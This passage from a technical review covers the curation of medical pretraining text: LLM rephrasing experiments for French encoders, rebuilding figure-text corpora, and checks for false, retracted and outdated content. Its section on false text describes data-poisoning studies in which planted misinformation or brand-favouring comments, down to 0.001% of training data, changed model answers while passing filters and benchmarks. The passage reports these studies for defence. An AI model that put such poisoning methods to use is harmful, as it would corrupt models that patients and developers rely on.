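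Rewritten text also worked better when mixed with original text. The model trained only on tutorials scored 12.32, nearly 2 points below the model trained on the mixture. When the team rewrote weak pages, those with the lowest educational scores, and combined them with good original pages, the average score was 12.99, against 11.82 for good pages alone. Rewriting good pages instead gave 14.30, so the weak pages provided about half as much gain.

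### A recipe for medical text

Huang and colleagues built medical training text for their French encoders by adapting Massive Genre-Audience reformulation (MGA), a rephrasing method in which a language model proposes a genre and an audience for each document and then rewrites the document to suit them. They kept the two stages but changed the instructions in both.

In the planning stage, the model first checks whether the document contains enough medical content. If it does not, the program drops the document, which saves compute and removes the pages where the model would be most likely to make things up. For the rest, the model lists five to seven genres that would suit the content, such as a discharge summary or a drug information sheet, and four or five audiences, such as nurses or pharmacists. After listing both, it combines them into pairs that occur in real medical writing, because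 models that choose genre and audience together tend to propose patient education for lay readers repeatedly. The program picks one pair at random, so each remaining document yields one rewritten version.

In the writing stage, the model must keep every medical fact, including doses, expressions of doubt and negations such as "no fever". It removes advertising, disclaimers and filler, and it may not add diagnoses, values or even synonyms. It replaces blanked-out names and addresses with varied invented ones. The program also sets the register, either full sentences or the clipped style of hospital notes, and one of three levels of abbreviation. An encoder may therefore be trained on one document that spells out a disease and another that abbreviates it, with different words around it each time.

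### The gain at two scales

To test the recipe, Huang and colleagues had five different models rewrite 100,000 French medical web pages, then trained one encoder from scratch on each version for 1 billion tokens. They also tried standard MGA with one of the five models. The table gives win probability (the share of head-to-head comparisons won) and the average F1 on six of the seven DrBenchmark tasks, excluding the one that involves marking time expressions.

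| Training text | Words | Average F1 | Win probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw web pages | 38 million | 47.2 | 55 |
| Standard MGA, Qwen3.5-35B | 50 million | 44.0 | 26 |
| Medical recipe, Qwen3.5-35B | 15 million | 53.6 | 95 |
| Medical recipe, Qwen3.5-122B | 16 million | 52.0 | 74 |
| Medical recipe, Gemma 4 26B | 16 million | 51.2 | 71 |
| Medical recipe, MedGemma 27B | 21 million | 42.7 | 24 |
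| Medical recipe, GPT-OSS-120B | 17 million | 39.7 | 5 |

The best version raised the average F1 by 6.4 points, a large gain from changing only the text. The gain seems to come from the instructions, because the same Qwen model gave a worse result than raw text under standard MGA. Standard MGA lengthened the corpus, while the medical recipe cut it by more than half.

The choice of rewriting model mattered even more than the instructions. Neither size nor medical training predicted the outcome, since GPT-OSS-120B came last and MedGemma, which Google trained for medicine, did much worse than the general Gemma model. Ratings of the rewritten text did not predict it either. Before training any encoders, the team had another language model rate samples from each candidate, and MedGemma's text scored 4.67 out of 5 for factual accuracy, against 4.71 for the Qwen model that performed best. A developer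 therefore has to train on the output to find out which model rewrites best.

The advantage mostly disappeared in a larger experiment with 1 million source pages and 20 billion training tokens per encoder. Qwen3.5-35B did all the rewriting in this table, and "filtered" means pages that passed both the density and educational-quality filters.

| Training text | Words | Average F1, seven tasks | Win probability |
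|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pages | 392 million | 65.5 | 54 |
| Rephrased pages | 158 million | 65.2 | 57 |
| Rephrased and all raw pages | 550 million | 65.8 | 65 |
| Rephrased and filtered raw pages | 211 million | 66.1 | 78 |
| Rephrased and filtered, 2:1 | 157 million | 64.7 | 44 |
| Rephrased and filtered, 1:1 | 105 million | 65.5 | 52 |
| Rephrased and filtered, 1:2 | 79 million | 63.4 | 19 |

Rephrased text alone won 36 of its 63 comparisons and raw text won 34, with almost the same average F1. Gemma's rewritten text had clearly beaten raw pages in the smaller experiment, but it lost to them here, with a win probability of 48%. The best mixture had a much higher win probability than raw text, but its average F1 was only 0.6 points higher.

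The gain of 0.6 points could easily be chance. In the filtering experiment, the same encoder design averaged 64.6 after equally long training on the whole raw collection. In this experiment, it averaged 65.5 after training on a raw sample about a twentieth of that size. Either it is better to train on less text repeated more often, or two runs on the same kind of text can differ by nearly a point. Both explanations make it hard to attribute the gain to rephrasing.

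The mixtures with less rephrased text, whose win probabilities ranged from 19 to 52, do not show the best proportion either, because the team reduced the share by discarding rephrased pages, which also made the corpora smaller. At roughly 1.4 tokens per word, the encoder with the 1:2 mixture went through its corpus about 180 times, compared with about 70 for the full mixture, and this repetition may explain its poor result. When Niklaus and colleagues varied the rewritten share from 10% to 90%, every mixture beat the baseline, and the best results came at 60% to 80%. Results varied across random seeds by less than half a point, a small fraction of the gain.

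The experiment also didn't include an encoder trained only on the filtered pages. Filtering alone raised the average F1 by 2.1 points in the earlier experiment, so it could account for the whole gain of the best mixture. The results at the two scales are still compatible, because rephrasing with a well-chosen model helped a lot when the encoder had little text and little training, and helped less as both increased. The benefit of filtering also shrinks as text and training increase.

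### The finished encoders

For the final training corpus, Huang and colleagues rewrote pages from all three of their web collections, producing 13.6 million documents with 4.5 billion words. Rewriting raised the share of medical terms in the average document from 7.9% to 16.4%. They combined this text with 3.8 billion words of filtered original pages and trained two encoders from scratch. They trained DoctoBERT-fr, which has an older design and takes short inputs, on 700 billion tokens, and DoctoModernBERT-fr, which accepts long inputs, on 240 billion.

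DoctoBERT-fr ranked first of 11 encoders on DrBenchmark, with the best score on five of the seven tasks. Its win probability was 97, compared with 89 for the runner-up.

The team also tested the encoders on private data from Doctolib, the French health company where they work. The task is to mark 21 kinds of item, such as drugs, test results and negations, in consultation summaries and patient records. The order changed:

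| Encoder | F1 on the private clinical task |
|---|---|
| DoctoModernBERT-fr | 79.40 |
| ModernCamemBERT-bio (French medical) | 78.95 |
| BioClinical-ModernBERT (English medical) | 78.74 |
| ModernCamemBERT (general French) | 78.62 |
| DoctoBERT-fr | 78.47 |
| DrBERT (French medical, trained on NACHOS) | 77.28 |

The top encoder leads by 0.45 points. The scores are averages of three fine-tuning runs, and the runs for the top two encoders varied by 0.22 and 0.41 points, so the lead is not quite convincing. DoctoBERT-fr, the clear winner on the public benchmark, scored below a general French encoder with no special medical training. The task has 287,000 training examples, and that much fine-tuning probably makes up for many differences in pre-training.

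Neither test measures what rephrasing contributed, because the team trained no full-size encoder without the rephrased text. The rewriting took about 4,900 GPU hours, compared with about 380 for training DoctoModernBERT-fr and 1,340 for DoctoBERT-fr. A hospital with a limited budget would get a more certain benefit from the density and quality filters, which need only a few hundred GPU hours. Developers who can use the published rephrased corpus don't need to run the rewriting themselves.

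### Invented facts

The main danger of rewriting medical text is that the new version may contain claims that the source did not make. Huang and colleagues measured how often this happened in their final corpus. They took 501 documents with their sources, a third from each web collection, and had a language model look for three faults:

| Fault | Share of documents |
|---|---|
| Invented facts about the case | 9.0% |
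| Changed relations between clinical facts | 3.6% |
| Altered negation | 1.6% |
| At least one of these | 10.4% |

The team then read every document flagged for invented facts and found most of the flags correct. In some cases, a thin or garbled source had passed the check for medical content and the model had turned it into a fluent clinical story. In others, the model had made a cautious statement sound certain, and in one it had reversed the meaning of a prescribing guideline.

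With a sample of 501 documents, the true rate of invented facts could plausibly be between 6.5% and 11.5%. The sample weighted the three collections equally, but ordinary web pages make up almost nine-tenths of the corpus, so the overall rate may differ. The team checked only the flagged documents, so the count excludes faults the language model missed. At a rate of about 10%, more than a million of the 13.6 million documents would contain at least one fault.

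Even the two examples that Huang and colleagues published to illustrate faithful rewriting change the content of their sources. One source is a story narrated by a newborn with a blocked nose and a heart defect, who has "tubes everywhere". The rewritten clinical note turns the tubes into intubation and venous lines and adds strict bed rest, which is not in the story. The other source is a forum thread in which a seller of essential oils replies that a substitution seems feasible. In the rewritten drug sheet, this becomes a validated change of dose, a vegetable oil becomes an essential oil, and a customer's remark about having no pain becomes an absence of chest pain.

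Changing the genre can make a claim look more reliable. In the drug sheet, a sales reply now reads like pharmacy reference text, so a model that uses style to judge which text to trust would learn to trust it too much. Rewriting also carries over errors from the source.

Invented facts do not show up in the encoder results, because an encoder can learn that "intubation" is a medical term as well from a false sentence as from a true one. A decoder that answers questions about treatment could repeat the false claim. It would see each invention only once, in a single pass over a large corpus, whereas encoders like these go through their text dozens of times. The medical rephrasing studies described here used encoders, so the effect of a 9% rate on a medical decoder is unknown.

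A program could catch some of these faults by comparing the numbers, drug names and negations in each rewritten document with those in its source and discarding documents that contain new ones. It would detect an added dose or drug, but not a cautious claim that had become a firm one.

### Rebuilding papers without generating text

Some text can be repaired without new wording. In *Beyond Captions*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 9.63 billion tokens of figures and text from biomedical papers using only the papers' own words. Their corpus, PMC-InterCPT, is for models that handle both images and text. They started from BIOMEDICA, a public set of 24 million figures from PubMed Central with their captions. Captions often give little of a figure's meaning, which is explained in the body of the paper.

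The team uses the figure numbers cited in a paper's text to match paragraphs to images. The program attaches a paragraph to a figure only if the paragraph cites it. If a paragraph cites two figures, both go into the same training example. If two passages about a figure come from distant parts of the paper, the program keeps only one, because joining them would create a sequence that no author wrote. It then removes any other figure that the remaining text no longer mentions. A classifier then removes garbled text, and the team chooses how much of each kind of image to include.

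To test the corpus, the researchers continued pre-training Qwen3.5-4B on it and on raw captions, then fine-tuned every model on the same 50,000 general examples. The medical average covers five tests, mostly questions about medical images.

| Continued pre-training text | Tokens | Medical average | General and scientific average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62.37 | 63.25 |
| Raw captions | 13.65 billion | 62.35 | 60.88 |
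| Raw captions | 9.63 billion | 62.47 | 60.21 |
| Rebuilt sequences | 9.63 billion | 63.93 | 63.32 |

Training on the rebuilt corpus gave medical test scores 1.46 points higher than training on the same number of raw tokens (95% interval 0.43 to 2.32), and 1.58 points higher than training on 42% more raw text. Training on raw captions did not improve medical scores compared with no continued pre-training, and it lowered the general average by 2 to 3 points. The rebuilt corpus's 3.11-point lead on the general tests therefore comes almost entirely from avoiding that loss. With a smaller Qwen model, the medical lead over matched raw captions was similar, at 2.36 points.

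These figures combine several steps. To separate them, Zhu and colleagues ran shorter experiments of 1 billion tokens and added one step at a time:

| Training text | Medical average |
|---|---|
| Raw captions | 62.90 |
| Captions with article text, not repaired | 61.82 |
| After reconstruction | 62.31 |
| After the quality filter | 62.35 |
| With a larger share of clinical and microscope images | 63.28 |

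Adding article text lowered the score by about a point. Reconstruction recovered half of that loss, and the quality filter, which removed only about 5% of the tokens, added almost nothing. The last step, changing the mix of images, gave the largest gain and was the only one that raised the score above that of raw captions. The team repeated this comparison with three sets of random seeds, and the changed mix scored higher each time, by 1.0 points on average. The filtered corpus without the changed mix scored between 61.24 and 62.35 in those three runs, so a single run is not enough to confirm the half-point gain from reconstruction.

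Two further runs tested the effect of the article text, using the same mix of images. Removing the text and keeping only the captions lowered the medical average from 63.28 to 62.50. Replacing each passage with a random one of the same length from the same paper lowered it to 61.52, about a point below captions alone. The random passages still covered the right subject, so the loss probably comes from pairing them with the wrong figures, though each result rests on one run.

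## False, retracted and outdated medical text

Rewriting can add false claims to a corpus, but many are already in the source text. Some web pages were wrong from the start, journals have retracted some papers, and some guidelines have gone out of date. Scores for educational quality and medical-term density do not measure accuracy, so fluent misinformation can pass both.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested how ordinary filters treat deliberately planted claims. In saved copies of web pages, they replaced the real comments with planted ones, then ran the pages through the filters behind Dolma 3, a large open corpus. Of the pages whose planted comments survived text extraction, 5.5% passed every filter, compared with 7.2% for pages with ordinary comments. The filters discarded most pages of both kinds but hardly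 distinguished planted text from ordinary text. They also score whole documents, so a false comment under a good article gets the article's score. Rewriting the text kept about two-thirds of the planted claims.

### The Alber experiment

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues measured how false medical text in training data affects the resulting model. According to the technology news site TechSpot, they started from The Pile, a public corpus for training general models, and chose 60 medical topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. These topics appear in about 4.5% of the corpus's documents. They then had GPT-3.5 write convincing false text and used it to replace 0.5% or 1% of the material on one of the three fields.

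Models trained on the altered corpora gave more false answers about the targeted topics and more harmful answers about other medical subjects. The team then lowered the share of false text in steps. The smallest share with a reported effect was 0.001% of the training data, and more than 7% of that model's answers contained false information. This figure overstates the effect because it includes mistakes that a model trained on the unaltered data would also have made. NYU Langone, the hospital where the team works, calls the increase in the risk of harm significant. In a run of 33.6 billion tokens, like those in the Biomed-Enriched experiment, 0.001% would be 336,000 tokens, about the length of two or three books.

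The altered models scored about as well as the control models on all five medical benchmarks the team used. Most curation studies rely on similar benchmarks, so a curation step could let in more false text without noticeably changing the scores they report. Instruction tuning and different prompts did not remove the effect.

The team's defence uses a knowledge graph, a network of checked relations such as which drug treats which disease. A program finds the medical terms in a model's answer and compares the phrases around them with the graph. In a simulation it caught 91.9% of the harmful content in near real time, and it runs on consumer hardware. That figure does not count true statements flagged by mistake. The program screens answers, not training text, so the false claims remain in the model.

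Graf and colleagues also found an effect at 0.001%, using planted text that favoured one brand over another, such as one vaccine maker over its rival. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the favoured brand in 63.7% of test pairs, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction tuning, the figures were 53.6% and 51.3%, a gap too small to distinguish from chance with 20 test pairs per pair of brands. This drop conflicts with Alber and colleagues' finding that tuning did not help. However, the two teams measured different things, and tuning may remove a brand preference more easily than a false medical claim.

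### The share of mentions that are false

A model learns a particular fact from the passages that mention it, so the false share of the whole corpus is an awkward measure. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) varied the false share among those passages. They continued pre-training four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on text about 52 well-established facts. Each fact had a plausible false version, such as "narcolepsy" instead of "insomnia" as the name for being unable to sleep. The text came in many styles, from forum posts to encyclopedia entries.

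| False share of the text about each fact | Answers giving the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | over 55% |

The models mostly swapped one answer for the other and did not become more uncertain. The corpus contained only these facts, so a real medical corpus would probably change a model's answers much more slowly. Answers about common facts also changed more than answers about specialised ones, which may be reassuring for medicine.

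If the harm from false text depends on its share of a subject's mentions, rare subjects are the most exposed. Ten false pages about a rare disease could be half of what the corpus contains on it, while ten about warfarin would be outnumbered by many thousands of correct ones. Filtering can make this worse, because a strict filter for educational text may keep a fluent false article and drop a terse, accurate case note.

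### Why benchmarks miss the damage

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained pairs of models on texts that differed only in whether they named the right or wrong capital for a set of countries. This control makes the benchmark result easier to interpret. With 1,000 false statements per country, eight models preferred the false capital in 95.8–100% of direct tests.

They then tested one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, on the full MMLU exam of 14,042 questions. The copy trained on false statements scored 4.39 points below the original model but only 0.31 points below the copy trained on true statements. In a second pair, trained on statements about the spleen, the copy trained on false statements scored 8.0 points below the original model and 0.21 below the copy trained on true ones. Nearly all of the loss came from continued pre-training on narrow text, whether true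 or false, so the exam scores did not reveal that the model had learned a false fact.

Asking a model about the fact directly is a better test but still an incomplete one. Tian and Rizoiu built a game in which a simple program picks a country's capital from eight cards, using only the model's yes-or-no answers. Training on false statements raised the rate of picking the planted capital by 1.7 to 14.4 points. It also lowered accuracy in all eight models, by 3.3 to 26.4 points, and some of the new errors were capitals unrelated to the false statements. Some models still preferred the right capital when asked directly, but their answers in the game led to the planted one. A medical model could likewise state the correct maximum dose and still choose the wrong treatment in a case that depends on it.

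### Retracted papers

Journals retract, or withdraw, papers for reasons that include fraud, mistakes, plagiarism and duplicate publication, and only some of these make the findings unreliable. A 2021 study by Hsiao and Schneider, listed in Manusights' overview of research on retraction, covered 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed, about 0.026% of the index. This share is much larger than Alber and colleagues' 0.001%, but retracted papers are scattered over thousands of subjects, and many of their claims are true.

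In *Tracking the Retracted Paper Mill Articles* (2026), Cheng, Yang and Allen counted 10,409 retracted papers, across all fields and up to 2024, from paper mills, which are businesses that produce and sell fake research. The real number of unreliable papers is higher, because journals can only retract the bad papers they find.

It is unclear how many retracted papers remain in training corpora, but they are easy to include by accident. According to *PMC Article Datasets*, PubMed Central's guide to its bulk downloads, the open-access collection includes retractions, corrections and expressions of concern, which its XML files label by type. The retraction label is on the notice rather than the withdrawn paper, so a program that deletes everything with that label may remove the warning and keep the paper. Filters that remove short documents probably have the same effect, because notices are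 short.

A corpus also becomes outdated after download. PubMed Central's older file lists marked whether each article had been retracted, as *FTP Service* describes, but PubMed Central removed the FTP service in August 2026. Its replacement deletes withdrawn files without notice, according to *Accessing PMC Article Datasets Using Amazon Web Services*, so developers have to compare their copy with the current inventory to find out which files were deleted.

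Several studies suggest that models repeat retracted claims. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, extracted 61 claims from retracted papers in all fields and asked GPT-4o-mini ten times whether each was true. It agreed about two-thirds of the time. They also had it rate the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise questionable papers 30 times each, and none of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error.

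Thelwall's (2026) follow-up, *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed retracted papers. The models described 82–88% of them as not retracted. Many answers cited only the lack of any mention of a retraction in the abstract, so the models may have learned more about the retractions than their answers showed.

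*AI misuse of retracted literature* tested chatbots with 93 questions based on retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT based its answer on a retracted paper 74 times, Grok 3 did so 53 times and DeepSeek once. Chat products can search the web, so these answers may not come from training data. None of the three studies compared models trained with and without the retracted papers, so they do not show how much removing the papers would help.

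Removing retracted papers from a corpus would still leave the later work that cites them. A 1998 study, summarised by Manusights, counted 2,034 citations of 235 retracted medical papers after the retraction notices. The researchers examined 299 of these citations, and only 19 mentioned the retraction.

### Superseded guidelines

Outdated advice is harder to find than retracted research because the articles that contain it are not withdrawn. In 2025 the European Association of Urology dropped its recommendations for the cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan after the drug lost its US approval for cancers of the urinary tract lining. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the old recommendations as an example of advice that a model can keep repeating. A 2023 article recommending the drug may be well written, come from a good journal and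 never be retracted.

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, measured how often models give outdated advice. They used more than 20,000 articles in PubMed Central to build 3,411 chains of successive guidelines, with each chain covering one topic and coming from one organisation. They then used language models to find recommendations that had changed and to write 721 questions about them. The options for each question are the current advice, the outdated advice, two wrong answers and "I don't know". The table shows the percentage of answers of each kind.

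| Model | Current | Outdated | Either wrong answer | Don't know or invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7 | 15.1 | 2.9 | 11.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1 | 16.9 | 3.1 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9 | 25.3 | 14.0 | 5.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.2 | 22.7 | 18.8 | 0.4 |
| MedGemma 4B | 60.1 | 25.0 | 14.8 | 0.2 |

Llama 3.1 8B chose the outdated advice almost four times as often as the average wrong answer, and GPT-5 chose it about ten times as often. When these models are wrong, they tend to follow the old guideline, although it may also have been the most plausible wrong option. MedGemma's medical training did not noticeably reduce outdated answers compared with the general Gemma model of the same size.

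Accuracy fell steadily as guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at a model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest this is because newer advice appears less often in the corpus, which fits the experiments on exposures. If 200 documents repeat the old recommendation and 20 give the new one, the old one accounts for 91% of the mentions.

The models also had trouble connecting advice with dates. On questions about what an earlier guideline had recommended, accuracy was 25–54% of its level on questions about current guidelines. When asked about changed recommendations year by year from 2000 to 2026, GPT-5 put the change at about the right year in 3.6% of cases, and the three smallest models tested never did.

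Developers could drop every document older than some year, but this would also remove older text on anatomy, rare diseases and other subjects that have not changed. A narrower filter could use chains like Guan and colleagues' to remove a guideline only when the organisation that issued it has replaced it. Textbooks and reviews that repeat the old advice would remain.

The second way is to put the year in front of each document, which keeps the old text and might let a model connect each recommendation to its period. Web address prefixes have helped general models in some experiments, but an address carries different information from a date. Guan and colleagues tested finished models, so their results show the problem but not whether either method would fix it. Dates also don't address regional differences. As *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*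 (2026) points out, diagnostic thresholds and approved drugs vary between countries, and a model trained mostly on US text may give US advice everywhere.

### What the available checks catch and cost

| Check | What it catches | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction list | Papers that journals have withdrawn | Very little computing, but the developer must repeat it as lists change |
| Source allow-list | Anonymous, commercial and planted web pages | Loss of varied text, including rare topics |
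| Knowledge graph | Claims that contradict recorded relations | Building the graph, and true text lost to false alarms |
| Expert sampling | Bad sources and common kinds of error | Clinicians' time |

Retraction lists are worth using because they take little effort to apply, although removing one paper in 4,000 is unlikely to change benchmark scores much. An allow-list, which admits only sources the developer trusts, would keep out most planted text, but trusted sources also contain outdated advice. An allow-list can also make the corpus too uniform. Encoders trained on NACHOS, which comes only from selected French medical websites, performed worse than encoders trained on filtered pages from the wider web.

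Alber and colleagues tested their knowledge graph on model answers, so their result does not show that such a graph could clean a corpus before pre-training. False claims are probably much rarer in a corpus than in the output of a deliberately corrupted model, so a larger share of the flagged passages would be true. Suppose one passage in 1,000 is false, and the program catches 91.9% of these but also flags 1% of true passages. In a million passages, it would flag 919 false ones and 9,990 true ones. Losing 1% of the text does little harm if the losses are random, but the program would probably flag new findings more often, because they are missing from the graph just as false claims are. It would probably also flag more articles that debunk myths, because they have to state the myth.

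Experts can judge claims that no list or graph covers, but they can only read a sample. If a clinician reads 300 documents and finds no false ones, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.001% would take about 300,000 documents, or 25,000 hours of reading at five minutes each. Sampling is therefore useful for comparing sources or finding a common fault, but not for showing that a corpus is clean.

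A language model could read far more, but it is bad at judging whether a paper is sound. When Thelwall asked three models whether published papers contained clear errors in their methods, Gemma 3 27B answered yes for at least 97% of the papers in each of eight journals. Thelwall checked some of the claimed errors by hand and found that many were wrong or trivial. *Pub-Guard-LLM* (2025) describes a model built to detect retracted biomedical papers, with a test set of 12,192 PubMed articles. The model could in principle screen a corpus, although its developers present it as an aid for journal editors.

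Graf and colleagues propose treating user comments separately during extraction, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing snapshots of a page to find text added since the last crawl. They did not test any of these methods in pre-training.

Tian and Rizoiu continued the pre-training of a Qwen3.5 model on false Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, on corrected versions of the posts, or on neutral text of the same length. The false posts said that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists, when in fact police had charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires. When asked for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, the model trained on the false posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

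Correcting a document before training can therefore work nearly as well as removing it, at least when the developer knows which documents are false. Correction after training was less effective. In the capitals experiment, further training on true statements restored the right answers to direct questions but did not correct the decisions that depended on those answers.

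## How much domain text, from which sources, and in what mix

Each filter or accuracy check leaves less text, and in practice filters delete useful passages along with worthless ones. Filtering therefore helps only if the model can do without the discarded text, which depends on how much domain text it needs and what the discarded sources contained.

### How little text is enough

Encoders cope with repeated text better than decoders because an encoder predicts a partly different set of tokens on each pass, whereas a decoder predicts all of them every time. If the training program masks a new random 15% of the tokens on each pass, the chance that it has never masked a particular token after $k$ passes is $0.85^k$, which is 85% after one pass, 20% after ten and 5% after 19.

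*The Effects of In-Domain Corpus Size on pre-training BERT* (Sanchez and Zhang, 2022) covers corpora well below the 20 GB that developers then considered a good target for a specialised encoder. Sanchez and Zhang trained models from scratch on 4 GB (about 400,000 papers), 8 GB and 12 GB of full papers from PubMed Central. Each run lasted 67,000 steps (parameter updates), so the models with less text repeated it more often. The researchers also measured a 4 GB model after a single pass through its text and after 130,000 steps. They report F1 scores averaged over five fine-tuning runs.

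| Training text | Passes | Finding disease names | Labelling abstracts by cancer topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text (BERT) | – | 84.3 | 79.0 |
| 4 GB | 1 | 87.0 | 78.6 |
| 4 GB | 19 | 87.7 | 81.1 |
| 4 GB | 37 | 87.0 | 81.2 |
| 8 GB | 10 | 87.9 | 82.5 |
| 12 GB | 6 | 88.0 | 81.4 |
| About 21 GB (PubMedBERT) | – | 87.8 | 82.3 |

A model trained with one pass over 4 GB of domain text beat BERT by 2.7 points at finding disease names, and no later run added more than another point. Part of this gain probably comes from the new vocabulary, which was built from medical papers and shares only 52% of its entries with BERT's. Topic labelling improved only with repeated passes. On that task the 8 GB model beat the 12 GB model, which suggests that a one-point gap between sizes is mostly noise. On a third test, PubMedQA, all the models scored about 55%.

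Later encoder experiments also suggest that a modest amount of domain text can be enough. In Laï-king and Paroubek's runs, a random quarter of the PubMed abstracts worked as well as a random half. *CamemBERT-bio* (2023) describes a French encoder that set new best results on French medical tasks after continued pre-training on 413 million words, probably less than 3 GB. However, Chan, Schweter and Möller found in *German's Next Language Model* (2020) that adding more text improved their general German encoders.

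Decoders that already have some medical knowledge can stop improving even sooner. In *Is Biomedical Specialization Still Worth It?*, Mannion, Macaire and colleagues (2026) continued pre-training four general Qwen3 models for about 2.5 passes over PARCOMED, an 884-million-word collection of French medical text. Scores on French medical tests changed little, and several averages fell in the later part of the run. The checkpoint with the most improved test scores came a third of the way through, before the end of the first pass. *Medical Knowledge Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2025), another French study, similarly reports that continued pre-training clearly helped a general model but did little for models that already had medical knowledge.

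### The claim that cleaning hardly matters

If a few gigabytes of domain text are enough, developers can filter heavily. For ChristBERT, a family of German medical encoders, He, Frei and Schmitt (2026, *The word and the way*) instead chose quantity and variety over quality, citing earlier studies that found extensive cleaning made a negligible difference. Their corpus has 1.83 billion words (13.5 GB), about half of them machine-translated from English.

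| Source | Original language | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV | English | 734 million |
| Nursing and healthcare journals | German | 405 million |
| Springer Nature publications | German | 259 million |
| PubMed Central papers | Almost all English | 220 million |
| Theses from the Charité hospital in Berlin | German | 90 million |
| Health web pages | German | 69 million |
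| Medical Wikipedia | German | 50 million |

He and colleagues did clean this text, using a classifier to remove non-medical content from the web pages and deleting duplicates, very short documents and pages with encoding errors. They limited the translated papers to the second half of 2020, partly to avoid an excess of COVID-19 papers and the uniform style of AI-written ones. The translation program often repeated phrases when given long passages, so they limited its input to 384 tokens. Their preference for quantity therefore shows mainly in the sources they accepted, including translations that no clinician checked.

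The claim about cleaning cites three studies, and each one tested something narrower.

Bressem, Papaioannou and colleagues (2023), in *MEDBERT.de*, tested the removal of near-duplicates from one source, the 4.5 million radiology reports in their German medical corpus. Many of these reports were almost identical. They compared reports by word counts and deleted those that were too similar to another one. Comparing every pair took too much computing, so they checked only short reports. This removed about 850,000 reports, probably less than a tenth of the corpus, and left the textbooks, journals and theses unchanged. They then trained one encoder from scratch on the corpus with the near-duplicates and another on the corpus without them. The table gives macro F1, which averages the F1 of each label and so weights rare and common labels equally.

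| Task | All reports | Near-duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| Findings in chest CT reports | 81.46 | 78.77 |
| Findings in chest X-ray reports | 67.06 | 66.92 |
| Diagnosis codes from discharge notes | 23.41 | 21.44 |
| Procedure codes from discharge notes | 20.48 | 21.33 |
| Procedure codes from surgery reports | 66.39 | 65.28 |
| Terms in wrist scan reports | 59.11 | 58.15 |
| Terms in synthetic case reports | 75.60 | 75.20 |
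| Terms in cancer guidelines | 75.93 | 75.57 |

The model trained on all reports did better on seven of the eight tasks, by 0.85 points on average, and had a higher area under the ROC curve on five. Most of the gaps are small, and the private tests had only 500 texts each, so removing these duplicates made no clear difference. The length of training may explain why. At the stated batch sizes, each model trained on up to 85 billion tokens, roughly 60 passes over the corpus, so even the encoder trained on the smaller version processed every report dozens of times. Bressem and colleagues suggest that their deduplication was too limited to show an effect.

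The second study, *CamemBERT* (2019), reports on general French encoders. A model trained on 4 GB of web text did about as well as one trained on all 138 GB of the same collection, which is evidence against the importance of quantity. Models trained on 4 GB samples of two web collections also did consistently better than a model trained on French Wikipedia, apparently because Wikipedia, though cleaner, was all written in one style. The two web samples gave similar results, although one collection had been cleaned with only simple rules and the other had been filtered for pages that resembled Wikipedia. Both were general text, so the comparison could not show what medical filtering would do.

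The third study comes closest to testing quality against variety. In *On the Impact of Cross-Domain Data on German Language Models*, Dada, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained encoders called GeBERTa on two corpora of the same size. The "quality" corpus contained Wikipedia, news and the web pages most like Wikipedia, all deduplicated. They built the "variety" corpus by replacing a random part of the web pages with Reddit posts, holiday reviews, laws, novels and medical text, much of it noisy or machine-translated. These added sources made up about a quarter of the variety corpus's 35.8 billion tokens, and medical text about a tenth.

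| Test | Quality, smaller model | Variety, smaller model | Quality, larger model | Variety, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names in news and Wikipedia | 87.80 | 88.06 | 88.69 | 88.84 |
| Questions about Wikipedia | 78.01 | 78.54 | 83.54 | 82.52 |
| Offensive tweets | 51.81 | 53.16 | 51.84 | 53.76 |
| Terms in cancer guidelines | 78.08 | 78.13 | 78.13 | 78.35 |
| Terms in synthetic case reports | 66.04 | 68.37 | 68.91 | 70.02 |
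| Average of eight tests | 75.53 | 76.51 | 77.18 | 77.67 |

The variety corpus raised the average by about a point for the smaller model and half a point for the larger one. The larger model's gain is within the 0.7 to 0.8 point variation between fine-tuning runs. The clearest gains came on text that resembled the added sources, such as tweets and case reports. Dada and colleagues compared different kinds of text, not cleaned and uncleaned versions of the same text. Most of both corpora had already been heavily cleaned. Deduplication alone removed 35.3 billion of the 74.6 billion tokens of web text, after two earlier rounds by other teams.

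The three studies support using varied text and show that an encoder can do well on a few gigabytes. They give little reason to skip cleaning. In experiments that matched the number of tokens, text chosen by Huang and colleagues' density filter for encoders and by Duan and colleagues' selection method for decoders gave better results than unselected text.

He and colleagues did not test the claim either, because they trained all three encoders on the same corpus. One continued from GeistBERT, a general German encoder trained on about 1.3 terabytes of text. The other two started from scratch, one with GeistBERT's vocabulary and one with a new medical vocabulary. The best of the three scored an F1 of 84.74 at finding diagnoses, treatments and drugs in cancer discharge summaries, against 77.69 for GeistBERT. The version that continued from GeistBERT scored 81.87, so a good part of the lead seems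 to come from the new vocabulary rather than the corpus.

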